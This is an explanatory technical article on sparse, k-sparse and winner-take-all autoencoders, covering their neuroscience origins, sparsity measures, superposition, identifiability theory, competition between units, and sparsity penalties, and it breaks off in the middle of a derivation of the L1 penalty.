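# Sparse, k-Sparse and Winner-Take-All Autoencoders as Sources of Interpretable Codes

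## What are a sparse code, a selective unit and an interpretable feature?

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input through a hidden layer in which only a few elements may be active at once. Researchers have trained such networks on photographs, on word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for words) and, more recently, on the internal activity of language models. They are mainly interested in the hidden layer, because they hope that each element will stand for one thing a person could name, such as an edge at a certain angle or an apostrophe, so that a list of the active elements would describe the input. Writers often use "sparse", "selective" and "interpretable" interchangeably for such a layer, but a hidden layer can have one of these properties without the others.

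### The autoencoder and its dictionary

Write x for the input, a list of n numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in a small picture. The encoder turns x into a code z, a list of m numbers, and the decoder turns z back into x̂, an approximation of x. In the common one-layer version:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

W and D are matrices of weights, b and c are constant offsets, and ReLU is the function that replaces every negative number with zero. One element of the code is a unit, and the number zᵢ that it takes for a given input is its activation. Training adjusts the weights and offsets over many inputs so as to make the squared error small:

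‖x − x̂‖² = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²

Minimizing reconstruction error does not by itself keep most activations at zero, so a sparse autoencoder needs another constraint, often a penalty added to the error. A k-sparse autoencoder instead keeps only the k largest activations for each input, and a winner-take-all autoencoder keeps only each unit's largest activations across a batch of inputs. The number of units active for one input is called L0.

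The decoder is linear, so it reconstructs the input as a weighted sum of vectors. Each unit i has a vector dᵢ, the same length as the input, and adds zᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction. If the inputs are images, dᵢ is also an image, so one can look at it directly. The m vectors together are called the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses W as the encoder matrix and its transpose as the decoder matrix D, so the pattern that activates a unit is also the pattern the unit adds to the reconstruction.

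A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more vectors than the input has dimensions. Cunningham and colleagues set the dictionary's size as a multiple of the input's, so a ratio of 2 on an input of 512 numbers gives 1,024 vectors. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, compare the number of vectors with the "effective" dimensionality of the input, which for pictures is lower than the number of pixels because neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other.

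When a dictionary is overcomplete, different codes can reconstruct the same input equally well. Suppose the input has two numbers and the dictionary has three vectors of length 1, d₁, d₂ and d₃, pointing 120 degrees apart. The three vectors sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every entry of a code doesn't change the reconstruction. The codes (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) therefore all reconstruct the input x = d₁ exactly. Their squared error is the same, but preferring codes with few active units singles out (1, 0, 0), which has only one.

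### Origins in neuroscience

The idea of a sparse code comes from neuroscience and predates sparse autoencoders. Horace Barlow proposed in the early 1970s that sensory systems represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. In 1990, Peter Földiák built a small network that learned such a code. According to *Sparse coding* (Földiák and Endres, 2008), the network's input connections strengthened when the units they joined were active together. Connections between neighbouring units changed in the opposite direction, which made those units less likely to be active together, and each unit adjusted its own threshold.

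A sparse code can represent far more items than a local code while keeping few units active at once. With 100 on/off units, a local code, which gives each item its own unit, can represent 100 items, while a sparse code with exactly five active units per item can represent about 75 million. A dense code can use all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, but reading any one item requires looking at the whole population, and two superimposed items become jumbled. In *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, Földiák also credits sparse codes with fast learning, good generalization and the ability to represent several items at once, whereas a dense code can represent only one.

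*Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) made the idea famous. Olshausen and Field took patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes in the American Northwest and looked for 192 basis functions (a dictionary, in the terms used here) that would rebuild each patch with low squared error and few large coefficients. The algorithm had no encoder, so it computed the coefficients anew for each patch by minimizing the combined squared error and sparsity penalty, and then adjusted the dictionary slightly.

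Most of the functions it learned were small oriented edge detectors, each confined to one place in the patch and tuned to one range of scales. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see, fit roughly the same description. The match is close but not exact, since the learned functions were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for the cells. Principal component analysis, which finds the uncorrelated directions of greatest variance and does not favor sparsity, gives patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly do not resemble any known cell.

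People still disagree about whether the cortex itself is optimized for sparsity. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, recorded from 15 ferrets at ages from eye opening to adulthood. The ferrets' responses became less sparse with age on all three measures, whereas a sparse coding model becomes sparser as it learns. In contrast, *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports that in awake macaques only about 0.5% of the neurons reached half of their maximal response to a given natural image. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, however, describes visual neurons as distributed rather than strongly sparse. Some of this disagreement is probably about how strong a response must be to count.

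### Two ways of being sparse

Activity can be counted across units or across inputs. A code has population sparsity if few of its units are active for a given input. Lifetime sparsity is a property of a single unit, which has it if it is active for few inputs. The table shows two codes for the same four inputs, with 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
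|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Code A has population sparsity because only one of its four units is active for each input. That unit is always A1, so A1 has no lifetime sparsity, and A2, A3 and A4 are dead units, meaning they are never active. In code B, each unit has lifetime sparsity because it is active for only one input in four, but population sparsity fails at input 1, where all the units are active. Földiák and Endres use perfectly correlated units like those of code B to argue that penalizing each unit's own activity cannot guarantee a sparse code.

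Both codes have four active entries out of sixteen, so both have an average L0 of 1. For on/off units, the average fraction of active units per input always equals the average fraction of active inputs per unit, because both are the number of active entries divided by the total number of entries. Papers on sparse autoencoders usually report L0 as an average, which is the same for A, B and a code in which each input has its own unit.

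For activations that vary in strength, neuroscientists often use a measure that Berkes and colleagues take over from earlier work:

S = [1 − (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)] / (1 − 1/N)

Here r runs over N activations. S measures population sparsity when the activations come from a row of the table, and lifetime sparsity when they come from a column. It is 1 when only one value is nonzero and 0 when all the values are equal, so every row of code A scores 1 and column A1 scores 0. S is undefined for a row of zeros, and Berkes and colleagues leave such moments out of their recordings.

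The two averages agree if the units are statistically independent, which real neurons are not. Perrinet (2015), in *Sparse models for Computer Vision*, goes further and writes that, assuming the statistics are ergodic, sparsity across a population should imply lifetime sparsity for any neuron. Ergodic here means roughly that one unit watched for a long time looks like the whole population at one moment. Code A breaks that assumption, and the autoencoder's equations don't enforce it.

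Both codes describe the inputs poorly, because code A gives all four the same codeword and code B only separates the first from the rest. Requiring accurate reconstruction rules out such codes.

### Sparse, selective and interpretable

One can tell that a code is sparse from its activations alone, without looking at the inputs, so sparsity doesn't show what the units represent. Földiák and Endres note that one could assign each item a random codeword from among those with few active units. The code could be as sparse as desired, but each unit would be active for items with nothing in common.

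A selective unit responds to one kind of input and not to others. In neuroscience "selectivity" often just means lifetime sparsity, but the random code is a good reason to distinguish the two. Testing for selectivity requires looking at which inputs activate the unit. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues did this for the neurons of an ordinary image classifier in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (2017). For each neuron they collected up to 100 images that activated it most and computed (N − M)/(N − 1), where N is the number of images and M is the smallest number of classes that accounts for a fixed share of the activation. A neuron whose top images all show ladybugs scores 1, and they found a ladybug neuron. But because the classes come from the image collection's labels, a neuron that responded reliably to one texture on lizards, tree trunks and gravel would be scored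 as unselective.

A unit is interpretable if a person, or a language model standing in for one, can describe it in a way that predicts when it is active. A unit can be selective without being interpretable. For example, a unit might be active only for a particular grain of texture somewhere between bark and gravel. All the patches that activate it are alike, and another network could learn to predict it, but no phrase would let a person pick those patches out beforehand. Real cases are harder to judge. When Rafegas and colleagues averaged the images that most activated each neuron, some averages showed a dog's face or a flower and others were a blur. A blur means that the images differ pixel by pixel, so the neuron may have no single preference, or it may have one that averaging hides.

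A rarely active unit is not necessarily interpretable either. Suppose a unit is active for one word in ten thousand, and half of those words are the digit 5 and half are surnames. It has high lifetime sparsity, but it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated concepts, whereas a monosemantic unit responds to one. The frequencies are invented, but the mixture is based on a real unit. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the first five units of an autoencoder trained on a language model's activations, and it described one as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns.

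They scored each description by having a language model use it to predict the unit's activations on other text, then measuring the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The unit for 5 and names scored 0.57, the highest of the five units. A description that joins two separate things can evidently predict activations quite well, so a good score doesn't prove that a unit is monosemantic. Another unit, which GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11. That description is useless for prediction, but the unit might still be selective for something GPT-4 missed.

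### Raw data, and the inside of another network

Some researchers train these autoencoders on raw data, such as pixels, to find structure in the data itself. Word vectors also count as raw data here, although a program made them, because the aim is to learn about the words. An overview table in *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) includes a k-sparse autoencoder that Subramanian and colleagues trained in 2017 on two standard sets of word vectors.

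Others want to explain a second network. They run text through a language model, record the activation vector at some layer for each word or word fragment, and train the autoencoder on millions of these vectors. Each input x is one such vector, and the dictionary is supposed to list what the model represents at that layer.

Researchers use a dictionary for this instead of examining the model's neurons directly because many of those neurons are polysemantic. A proposed explanation, which Cunningham and colleagues take from Elhage and colleagues (2022), is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

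For example, a network with two neurons could store three features along the three vectors at 120 degrees. When only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the state of the network is d₁. Projecting that state onto the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the readout is exact. When the first two features are present, each with strength 1, the projections are ½, ½ and −1, so both features are read at half strength. When all three are present at that strength, the vectors cancel and all three readouts are zero. This kind of storage is useful only if features are rarely present together, which is why the hypothesis requires them to be sparse. Each neuron changes with more than one feature, so someone who examined the neurons one at a time would call both polysemantic.

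Klindt and colleagues illustrate the assumption that concepts add up as vectors. They gave an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both, and the sum of the first two internal vectors was close to the third. Across ten further examples, the effect was clear in the network's representation and absent in the raw pixels. These results support the assumption, but they do not show that there are more concepts than dimensions, because concepts would add up just as well if each had its own dimension.

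If superposition is right, a sparse autoencoder with an overcomplete dictionary suits the problem, because it is designed to find more directions than there are dimensions, on the assumption that few are in use at a time. Results on compressed sensing, which Klindt and colleagues invoke, show that under certain conditions one can recover sparse features from fewer measurements than there are features. For a real language model, nobody has the true list of features to compare with the dictionary, so researchers use measures of interpretability as a proxy.

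## Why should forcing sparsity make units selective?

The training objective of a sparse autoencoder concerns accuracy and sparsity, not selectivity. The reason to expect selective, or even interpretable, units anyway is an argument with three premises:

1. A few active causes, out of many possible ones, produce each input.
2. Training for accurate reconstruction with few active units recovers those causes, one per unit.
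3. The causes match concepts that people have.

If a unit represents one cause, and that cause is absent from most inputs, then the unit is selective, meaning that it is silent for most inputs and active for inputs that have something in common. Selectivity follows from the first two premises alone, but interpretability also requires the third.

Klindt and colleagues give a version of this argument for the case where the inputs are another network's activations. Their version also requires that the network represent the causes linearly, because otherwise a linear decoder could not rebuild the activations from them. To support this, they cite a theorem that a classifier trained to the global optimum recovers the variables behind its data up to a linear transformation. The theorem assumes as many dimensions as variables, whereas in superposition there are more variables than dimensions, and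 they list this as an open problem.

### Few causes out of many

The first premise rests mostly on common sense. A photograph contains only a few of the objects it could have contained, and a paragraph is in one language and about a few subjects.

It is less clear whether there is a definite list of causes at all. Klindt and colleagues concede that assuming one is controversial, and compare it to positing an ideal Platonic reality. Some of what varies in an image also doesn't seem to be an ingredient that is present or absent. An object always has a pose, and a full turn brings it back to where it started, so its poses lie on a closed curve rather than a line. Adding up ingredients also loses information, because "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" have the same sum whether the triangle is blue or red.

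Some evidence suggests that the structure of the data matters a great deal for selectivity, even without forced sparsity in the hidden layer. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, trained small classifiers on artificial inputs of 500 bits in ten classes. Members of a class shared a block of ones, and the other bits were random. They counted a hidden unit as selective if its activations for one class did not overlap with its activations for all the others.

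Usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden units were selective. There were many more when only one in nine of the random bits was a one, and almost none once random errors had erased about 40% of the shared block. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, raised the average number of selective units per network from 18 to about 74 at a dropout rate of 90%. These networks were classifiers, so the comparison with autoencoders is loose. Still, a sparsity constraint is evidently not necessary for selective units, and in these experiments they depended on the members of a class having something in common.

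### How sparsity singles out the source axes

Suppose there really are two sources, and the input is just the pair of their strengths. One possible dictionary has a vector along each source axis. Another has the same two axes rotated by 45 degrees, so that its vectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. For the moment, let activations be negative as well as positive. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, and both codes have the same squared length, so neither the reconstruction error nor a penalty on squared activations can distinguish them. The L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the activations, can:

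| Active sources | Code on source axes | L1 norm | Code on rotated axes | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |
| Only the second | (0, 1) | 1 | (0.71, −0.71) | 1.41 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 2 | (1.41, 0) | 1.41 |

If only one source is active at a time, a code aligned with the source axes has a lower sparsity penalty. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) describes the general point as one of symmetry, because rotating a dense code makes it no worse, while most rotations of a sparse code destroy its sparsity.

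The last row shows the opposite result. If the sources always occur together, the penalty is 2 for the source axes and 1.41 for a single merged unit, so minimizing it produces the merger. Zhao notes that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate such features without further assumptions. A person may well have separate names for two things that always occur together in the data, though one could argue that they are one cause as far as the data show.

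Most real cases are in between. Let a fraction p of the inputs contain both sources and the rest contain one. The average L1 norm is then 1 + p on the source axes and 1.41 on the rotated ones, so the source axes give the lower norm as long as p is below 0.41.

This calculation allows only two units, but an overcomplete dictionary has more. If we keep the two source axes and add the merged vector as a third unit, used when both sources are active, the average penalty falls from 1 + p to 1 + 0.41p. This is a reduction however rarely the sources coincide, even if they are statistically independent. So with units to spare, an L1 penalty encourages representing common combinations separately, which can obscure the causes that the same penalty singles out when units are scarce. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* raises this incentive as a limitation of sparse autoencoders trained on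 language models.

Independence alone isn't enough either. If each source varies evenly and independently between 0 and 1, the inputs fill a square. The average L1 norm is then 1 on the source axes and about 0.94 on the rotated ones, so minimizing the penalty now gives the wrong axes. A commenter made a similar point about the blog post *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy*, noting that the principal directions of such a square are its diagonals. The reply conceded that the true features of the post's first dataset were not the intended ones.

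If the sources are independent Gaussians with equal variance, no algorithm could identify their original axes from the data. The probability density of a pair of strengths depends only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from zero, so the data form a round cloud that is unchanged by rotation. Every choice of perpendicular axes therefore gives the same average L1 norm, and the same value of any other statistic. Sparse sources produce a cloud with arms, because most points lie near zero or along one of the source axes, and a sparsity penalty can use these arms to identify the axes.

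### What identifiability theory guarantees

Two perpendicular axes in a plane are an easy case. When there are more causes than dimensions, the data may not determine the dictionary and the codes. The model is identifiable if the data determine both, apart from the order and scale of the units.

A dictionary's spark is the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with no weight equal to zero, is zero. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that researchers should care more about whether autoencoders find consistent features, states the classical result that if the spark is greater than 2k, a code with at most k active units is unique. If two different codes of this kind gave the same reconstruction, subtracting one from the other would leave at most 2k vectors with a weighted sum of zero, which contradicts the spark being greater than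 2k.

The three vectors at 120 degrees from the previous section have a spark of 3, so a code with one active unit is unique. Uniqueness is not guaranteed with two active units. For example, if negative activations are allowed, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same reconstruction because d₁ + d₂ = −d₃.

The codes must also be diverse enough, with the causes appearing in many different combinations and strengths. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, worked out how many samples are needed under several assumptions about how the data arise. They conclude that when the conditions hold, any sparsity-constrained algorithm that reconstructs the data has recovered the original dictionary and codes.

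Later results relax the assumptions. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) shows that the recovered dictionary and codes remain close to the originals despite noise. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the number of features is unknown, and identifies the smallest set that accounts for the data. It still assumes a limit on the number of features in each data point, and at least as many data points as features.

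Klindt and colleagues quote a bound from compressed sensing on how many dimensions are enough to recover the causes. If at most K of N causes are active, recovery succeeds with high probability when the number of dimensions exceeds some constant times K log(N/K). With 50 active causes out of 50,000, K log(N/K) is about 345, so a few thousand dimensions might well be enough. However, the bound assumes that we already know the dictionary.

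Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define identifiability more modestly: a model is identifiable if independent training runs produce nearly the same dictionary and codes. Two runs that agree could both be wrong about the causes, but two that disagree can't both be right. Their theorem requires low reconstruction error on almost every input, and dictionary vectors that are close to perpendicular whenever they are active together or in a pair of observed inputs. Activations must also vary in strength, and no two units may always occur together. This last requirement excludes the case of the merged unit in the table.

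They also prove that a stable dictionary is not enough. For some dictionaries, two encoders can be equally accurate but activate different units on some inputs.

These theorems support the recovery premise, but only under conditions that real causes may well break. For example, one feature may occur only together with another, as every dog is also an animal. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found that a toy autoencoder that recovered independent features perfectly failed to do so when features were related in this way. Training also may not reach the optimum that the theory describes. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) fitted 200 autoencoders to synthetic data with nested features and saw neither full recovery nor merging, although reconstruction was nearly perfect.

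### One active unit and unlimited units

An autoencoder can be both sparse and accurate in a trivial way. After all the training inputs are scaled to length 1, each distinct input xᵢ gets its own unit, with xᵢ as its dictionary vector. The encoder computes the inner product of the current input with every stored one and keeps only the largest. The inner product is 1 for the matching unit and less than 1 for all the others, so the reconstruction is perfect with k = 1.

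An L1 penalty wouldn't rule out a dictionary that copies the training inputs, with one unit for each. If the dictionary vectors have length 1, the L1 norm of a code that reconstructs an input exactly can't be smaller than the input's length, and here it equals that length. Each unit is as selective as possible, since it is active for only one training input, but we learn nothing from the units about what the inputs have in common.

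So sparsity is useful only in combination with a limit on the number of units, which forces different inputs to share them. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) compares autoencoders of different widths and sparsities, all with the same test error, on the MNIST handwritten digits. The sparsest came fairly close to the limiting case, with units that resembled whole examples from the dataset. The densest had units for small, point-like bits of digits, or patterns like those of principal component analysis.

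In between, the units looked like pen strokes and could contribute to several digits. This setting had the smallest description length, which is roughly the number of bits needed to write down the data using the code. More active units mean more numbers to write down, and a wider dictionary means more bits to specify which unit is active. The judgment that strokes are the meaningful parts comes from looking at pictures, but it seems hard to dispute for digits.

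### Competition between units

The guarantees apply to codes that are both sparse and accurate. When the dictionary vectors overlap, measuring how well each one matches the input is not enough to compute such a code.

If two units have length-1 vectors d₁ and d₂ that are 60 degrees apart, an input equal to d₁ has inner products of 1 and ½ with them. An encoder that outputs these values will activate the second unit at half strength, although the first accounts for the whole input.

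The locally competitive algorithm, or LCA, which Rozell and colleagues proposed in 2008, deals with this by letting units inhibit each other. Each unit k has an internal state uₖ that changes over time:

τ duₖ/dt = bₖ − Σₙ Gₖₙaₙ − uₖ

aₖ = max(0, uₖ − λ)

Here bₖ is the match between the input and dₖ, Gₖₙ is the inner product of dₖ and dₙ, and the sum runs over all the other units. The activation aₖ is zero until the unit's state exceeds the threshold λ, and the constant τ sets how fast the state changes. An active unit inhibits every unit whose vector overlaps with its own, in proportion to the overlap. The activations settle where half the squared error plus λ times their L1 norm is smallest.

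With λ = 0.1, the example settles at activations of 0.9 and 0. Once the first unit is at 0.9, it subtracts 0.45 from the second unit's drive of 0.5, and the remaining 0.05 is below the threshold. This is "explaining away": the first unit has accounted for what the two vectors share, so there is no longer any evidence for the second. (The first unit ends up at 0.9 and not at 1 because the penalty also shrinks the activations that survive.)

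Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, studied what this does to selectivity. Their main tool was the iso-response surface, which is the set of all inputs that produce the same activation in a given unit. For a unit with a pointwise nonlinearity, i.e. one whose activation is some function g of its own match wₖ·x, the surface is flat. If e is any change to the input perpendicular to wₖ, then

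g(wₖ·(x + e)) = g(wₖ·x + 0) = g(wₖ·x)

so one can add as much of e as one likes without changing the activation. The input might come to look nothing like wₖ.

With lateral inhibition, a change perpendicular to one unit's vector can still alter that unit's response, because the change usually overlaps with some other unit's vector. In the example, adding to d₁ a perpendicular component of length 0.5 on the side of d₂ leaves the first unit's match at 1 but raises the second unit's match to 0.93. This is enough to activate the second unit, and the two units settle at about 0.64 and 0.51. The input would have to move further along d₁ to bring the first unit back to 0.9, so the surface of constant response bends away from the origin.

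To measure this in trained networks, Paiton and colleagues took flat slices through the space of possible images. One axis of each slice was the weight vector of the unit under study. The other was perpendicular to it, chosen either at random or so that the slice also contained another unit's weight vector. They fed the network a grid of 900 images from each slice and fitted curves to the points of equal response. For each network size, they tested 100 units with 600 slices per unit. The equal-response surfaces of LCA units bent away from the origin in nearly all the slices relevant to the data, and bent more strongly in more overcomplete networks.

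They then tested whether bent surfaces go with sharper tuning. They trained a linear autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder with sigmoid units (a pointwise nonlinearity) and an LCA network on a million patches of natural images, each network with 256 inputs and 768 units. All three learned oriented edge-like filters, but the LCA units were more selective for the orientation of striped gratings. Units with similar-looking filters can therefore differ in selectivity, so pictures of their weights are not enough to judge them by.

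In a further test, the LCA network and a linear network had identical weights. An LCA unit reached at least half of its maximum response for fewer of the 100,000 natural patches than a linear unit did, and those patches were closer in angle to the unit's weight vector. The identical weights make this comparison more convincing, but it doesn't fully isolate inhibition. The linear units also lacked the threshold, and a threshold alone would reduce the number of patches above half of the maximum.

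### How much of this can a one-pass encoder do?

The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder computes ReLU(Wx + b) once, with no settling. Its nonlinearity is pointwise, so each unit's iso-response surfaces are flat wherever the unit is active. Training can still tilt the encoder's weights away from the dictionary vectors. For example, if d₁ and d₂ are 60 degrees apart, the first unit can learn encoder weights perpendicular to d₂.

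With more units than dimensions, this eventually fails. Go back to the three vectors at 120 degrees, and suppose that one or two features are present, each with strength 1. The first unit ought to be 1 for the inputs d₁, d₁ + d₂ = −d₃ and d₁ + d₃ = −d₂. A ReLU doesn't alter positive numbers, so its weights w and offset b must satisfy

w·d₁ + b = 1, −w·d₃ + b = 1, −w·d₂ + b = 1

Adding the last two equations and substituting d₂ + d₃ = −d₁ gives w·d₁ + 2b = 2. With the first equation, this gives b = 1 and w·d₁ = 0. The other two equations then give w·d₂ = w·d₃ = 0, so w is zero and the unit outputs 1 for every input, including those without the first feature. No choice of weights works, but searching the nonnegative codes that reconstruct the input for the one with the smallest L1 norm gets all six cases right.

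*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves more generally that a one-pass encoder cannot recover all the sparse codes that compressed sensing theory says are recoverable. Such an encoder is "amortized", meaning that it learns one mapping for all inputs instead of solving a new problem for each, and the amortization gap is the resulting loss. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for each input. However, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an autoencoder with enough units can recover the features fully in the limit where nearly every input contains just one, provided that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. The 120-degree example fits both results,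 since its one-pass readout is exact for single features but fails for pairs.

A k-sparse autoencoder is an intermediate case. Its units compete, since whether one survives depends on the others, but a surviving unit keeps its full activation however close the runner-up was. In the 60-degree example with k = 1 and encoder weights equal to the dictionary vectors, as the input moves sideways from d₁, the first unit stays at 1 until the second overtakes it, then drops abruptly to 0.

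Nelson and colleagues measured how much more consistent codes become across runs when inference improves. They generated data with 768 dimensions from 4,096 random dictionary vectors and trained autoencoders that keep the k activations with the largest absolute values. For pairs of runs, they divided the number of units active in both by the number active in either. This ratio was 0.49 with a one-pass encoder. It rose to 0.91 when a slower search procedure computed the codes from the same learned dictionaries, so most of the disagreement came from the encoder rather than the dictionaries. An encoder with five rounds of interaction between units reached 0.997.

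On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder again reconstructed better than its one-pass counterpart, with an error of 0.148 compared with 0.179, but this time agreement between runs fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the more expressive encoder is harder to optimize. Another possible explanation is that real activations lack the tidy sparse structure of the synthetic data, so a better search for sparse codes has less to find.

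### What would it mean for a unit to learn a concept?

Suppose training does recover the causes. Klindt and colleagues then link them to human concepts by assuming that true features are more interpretable than mixtures of them. For example, a unit for elephants is easier to describe than a unit for elephants and balls. The assumption is plausible for elephants, but people's own groupings are not fixed. Klindt and colleagues give the example of apple, orange and android, where the odd one out is android if the subject is fruit and orange if it is operating systems.

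Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, make the question more precise by treating a concept as a set of inputs. A unit also defines a set, namely the inputs that activate it, and several units together define the smaller set of inputs that activate all of them. Learning a concept then means that the two sets match, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish three degrees of matching:

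- **Detection:** the unit is active for every example of the concept. A unit that is always active detects everything, so this is weak.
- **Separation:** the unit is also inactive for every input in the data that is not an example.
- **Approximation:** the unit's region matches the concept throughout the input space, including places where there are no data. This matters for inputs of a kind that nobody has tried yet.

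A single ReLU unit divides the space with a flat boundary, so it can separate a concept only if some flat boundary has all the examples on one side and everything else on the other. Several units can cut off non-examples on different sides, but even they fail if a non-example lies inside the concept's convex hull, which is the smallest region that contains the examples and every straight line between its points. These theorems are about what suitable weights could do and don't guarantee that training will find those weights.

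In a two-dimensional test with one concept surrounded by others, the best single ReLU unit had an F1 score of 0.41. (F1 combines the share of examples that a unit catches with the share of its activity that is correct, and 1 is perfect.) Seven units together reached 0.89, although most were unselective individually. Zhang and colleagues also tested ten image classes and five different star ratings of reviews. For thirteen of the fifteen concepts, a group of ReLU units scored better than any single one, but for twelve the best score overall came from a single unit of a k-sparse autoencoder. This fits the competition account above, because the competing units supply boundaries that a lone ReLU unit lacks.

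The same framework allows a direct test of whether units match human concepts. Zhang and colleagues searched 36 autoencoders trained on activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, for units that stand for the first letter of a word. For each letter, they picked the least frequently active unit that covered at least 70% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) starting with it. The tokens that activated the unit were roughly the same as those starting with the letter in only 5% of cases. The unit for b was also active for "getBean" and "listBox", so its concept was something like "b near the start". A rule written to describe that unit scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was 0.55.

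First letters are perhaps an unfair test, since they matter more to spelling than to meaning. Zhang and colleagues started from the units instead. They looked at pairs in which one fairly specific unit covered most of another's tokens, and 70% of these pairs made sense as a category and a member, such as news media and Reuters.

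## How do sparsity penalties work, and what do they not guarantee?

The arguments for selective units assume codes that are both accurate and sparse. One way to get them is to add a sparsity penalty to the reconstruction error:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × penalty

The coefficient λ sets how much extra reconstruction error training trades for a lower sparsity penalty. The penalty encourages sparse codes but doesn't require them, so the codes that training produces depend on what the penalty measures.

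### A target for each unit's average activation

One classic penalty is for sigmoid units, whose activations lie between 0 and 1. It starts from the average activation ρ̂ of each unit over all the training inputs. The researcher picks a low target ρ, such as 0.05, and each unit adds

KL(ρ‖ρ̂) = ρ log(ρ/ρ̂) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂))

to the penalty. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, for two coins that land heads with probabilities ρ and ρ̂. It is zero when the average is on target. With a target of 0.05 and natural logarithms, it is 0.017 for an average of 0.1 and 0.49 for an average of 0.5, and it goes to infinity as the average approaches 0 or 1. The penalty therefore also works against dead units.

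*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) traces this penalty to *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2* (Lee, Ekanadham and Ng, 2007), but the earlier paper penalized the squared gap (ρ − ρ̂)² instead. It also used a restricted Boltzmann machine, which learns to assign high probability to the training data, rather than an autoencoder.

Both formulas depend only on the average, which can hide very different behavior:

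| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unit Q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Unit P is active for every input and unit Q for half of them, but their penalties are equal whatever the target. A lower target doesn't help, since an activation of 0.05 for every input has the same average as an activation of 1 for one input in twenty and 0 for the rest.

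Penalizing reconstruction error rules out units with constant activations, because they carry no information about the input. It still allows a unit to vary only between 0.03 and 0.07, with a long dictionary vector to magnify the differences. SPINE, Subramanian and colleagues' autoencoder for word vectors, has an extra loss term that pushes activations towards 0 or 1.

Even if every unit behaves like Q, the penalty doesn't guarantee a sparse code for each input, as Makhzani and Frey note. The units could all be active for the same input, as in code B from the first section.

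The penalty can still greatly change what a network learns. Lee and colleagues trained two layers on patches of natural images and tested the second layer with pairs of lines meeting at an angle. With the penalty, 17% of the second-layer units responded most to angles between 60 and 120 degrees, compared with 2% without it. In the visual area they were modeling, 22% of neurons did.

The average is also awkward to compute because it covers the whole training set and changes with every weight update. Lee and colleagues estimated it from batches of 200 patches. Because this estimate biases the gradient, they let the penalty adjust only each unit's offset, which directly controls how easily the unit becomes active.

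Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, list further drawbacks of the KL version. It works only for some targets, and it is often very difficult to find a suitable λ. It is also undefined for a ReLU unit whose average activation exceeds 1: if the average is 1.5, the formula needs the logarithm of a negative number. (The squared gap doesn't have this last problem.)

### The L1 penalty and the soft threshold

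The L1 penalty is the L1 norm of the code, so it needs no target and no average over the training set. ReLU activations are never negative, so their L1 norm is their sum.

To see what it does, take one unit with a dictionary vector d of length 1 and an input gd, where g is the strength of the feature. If the activation is a, the reconstruction is ad and the loss is

(g − a)² + λa

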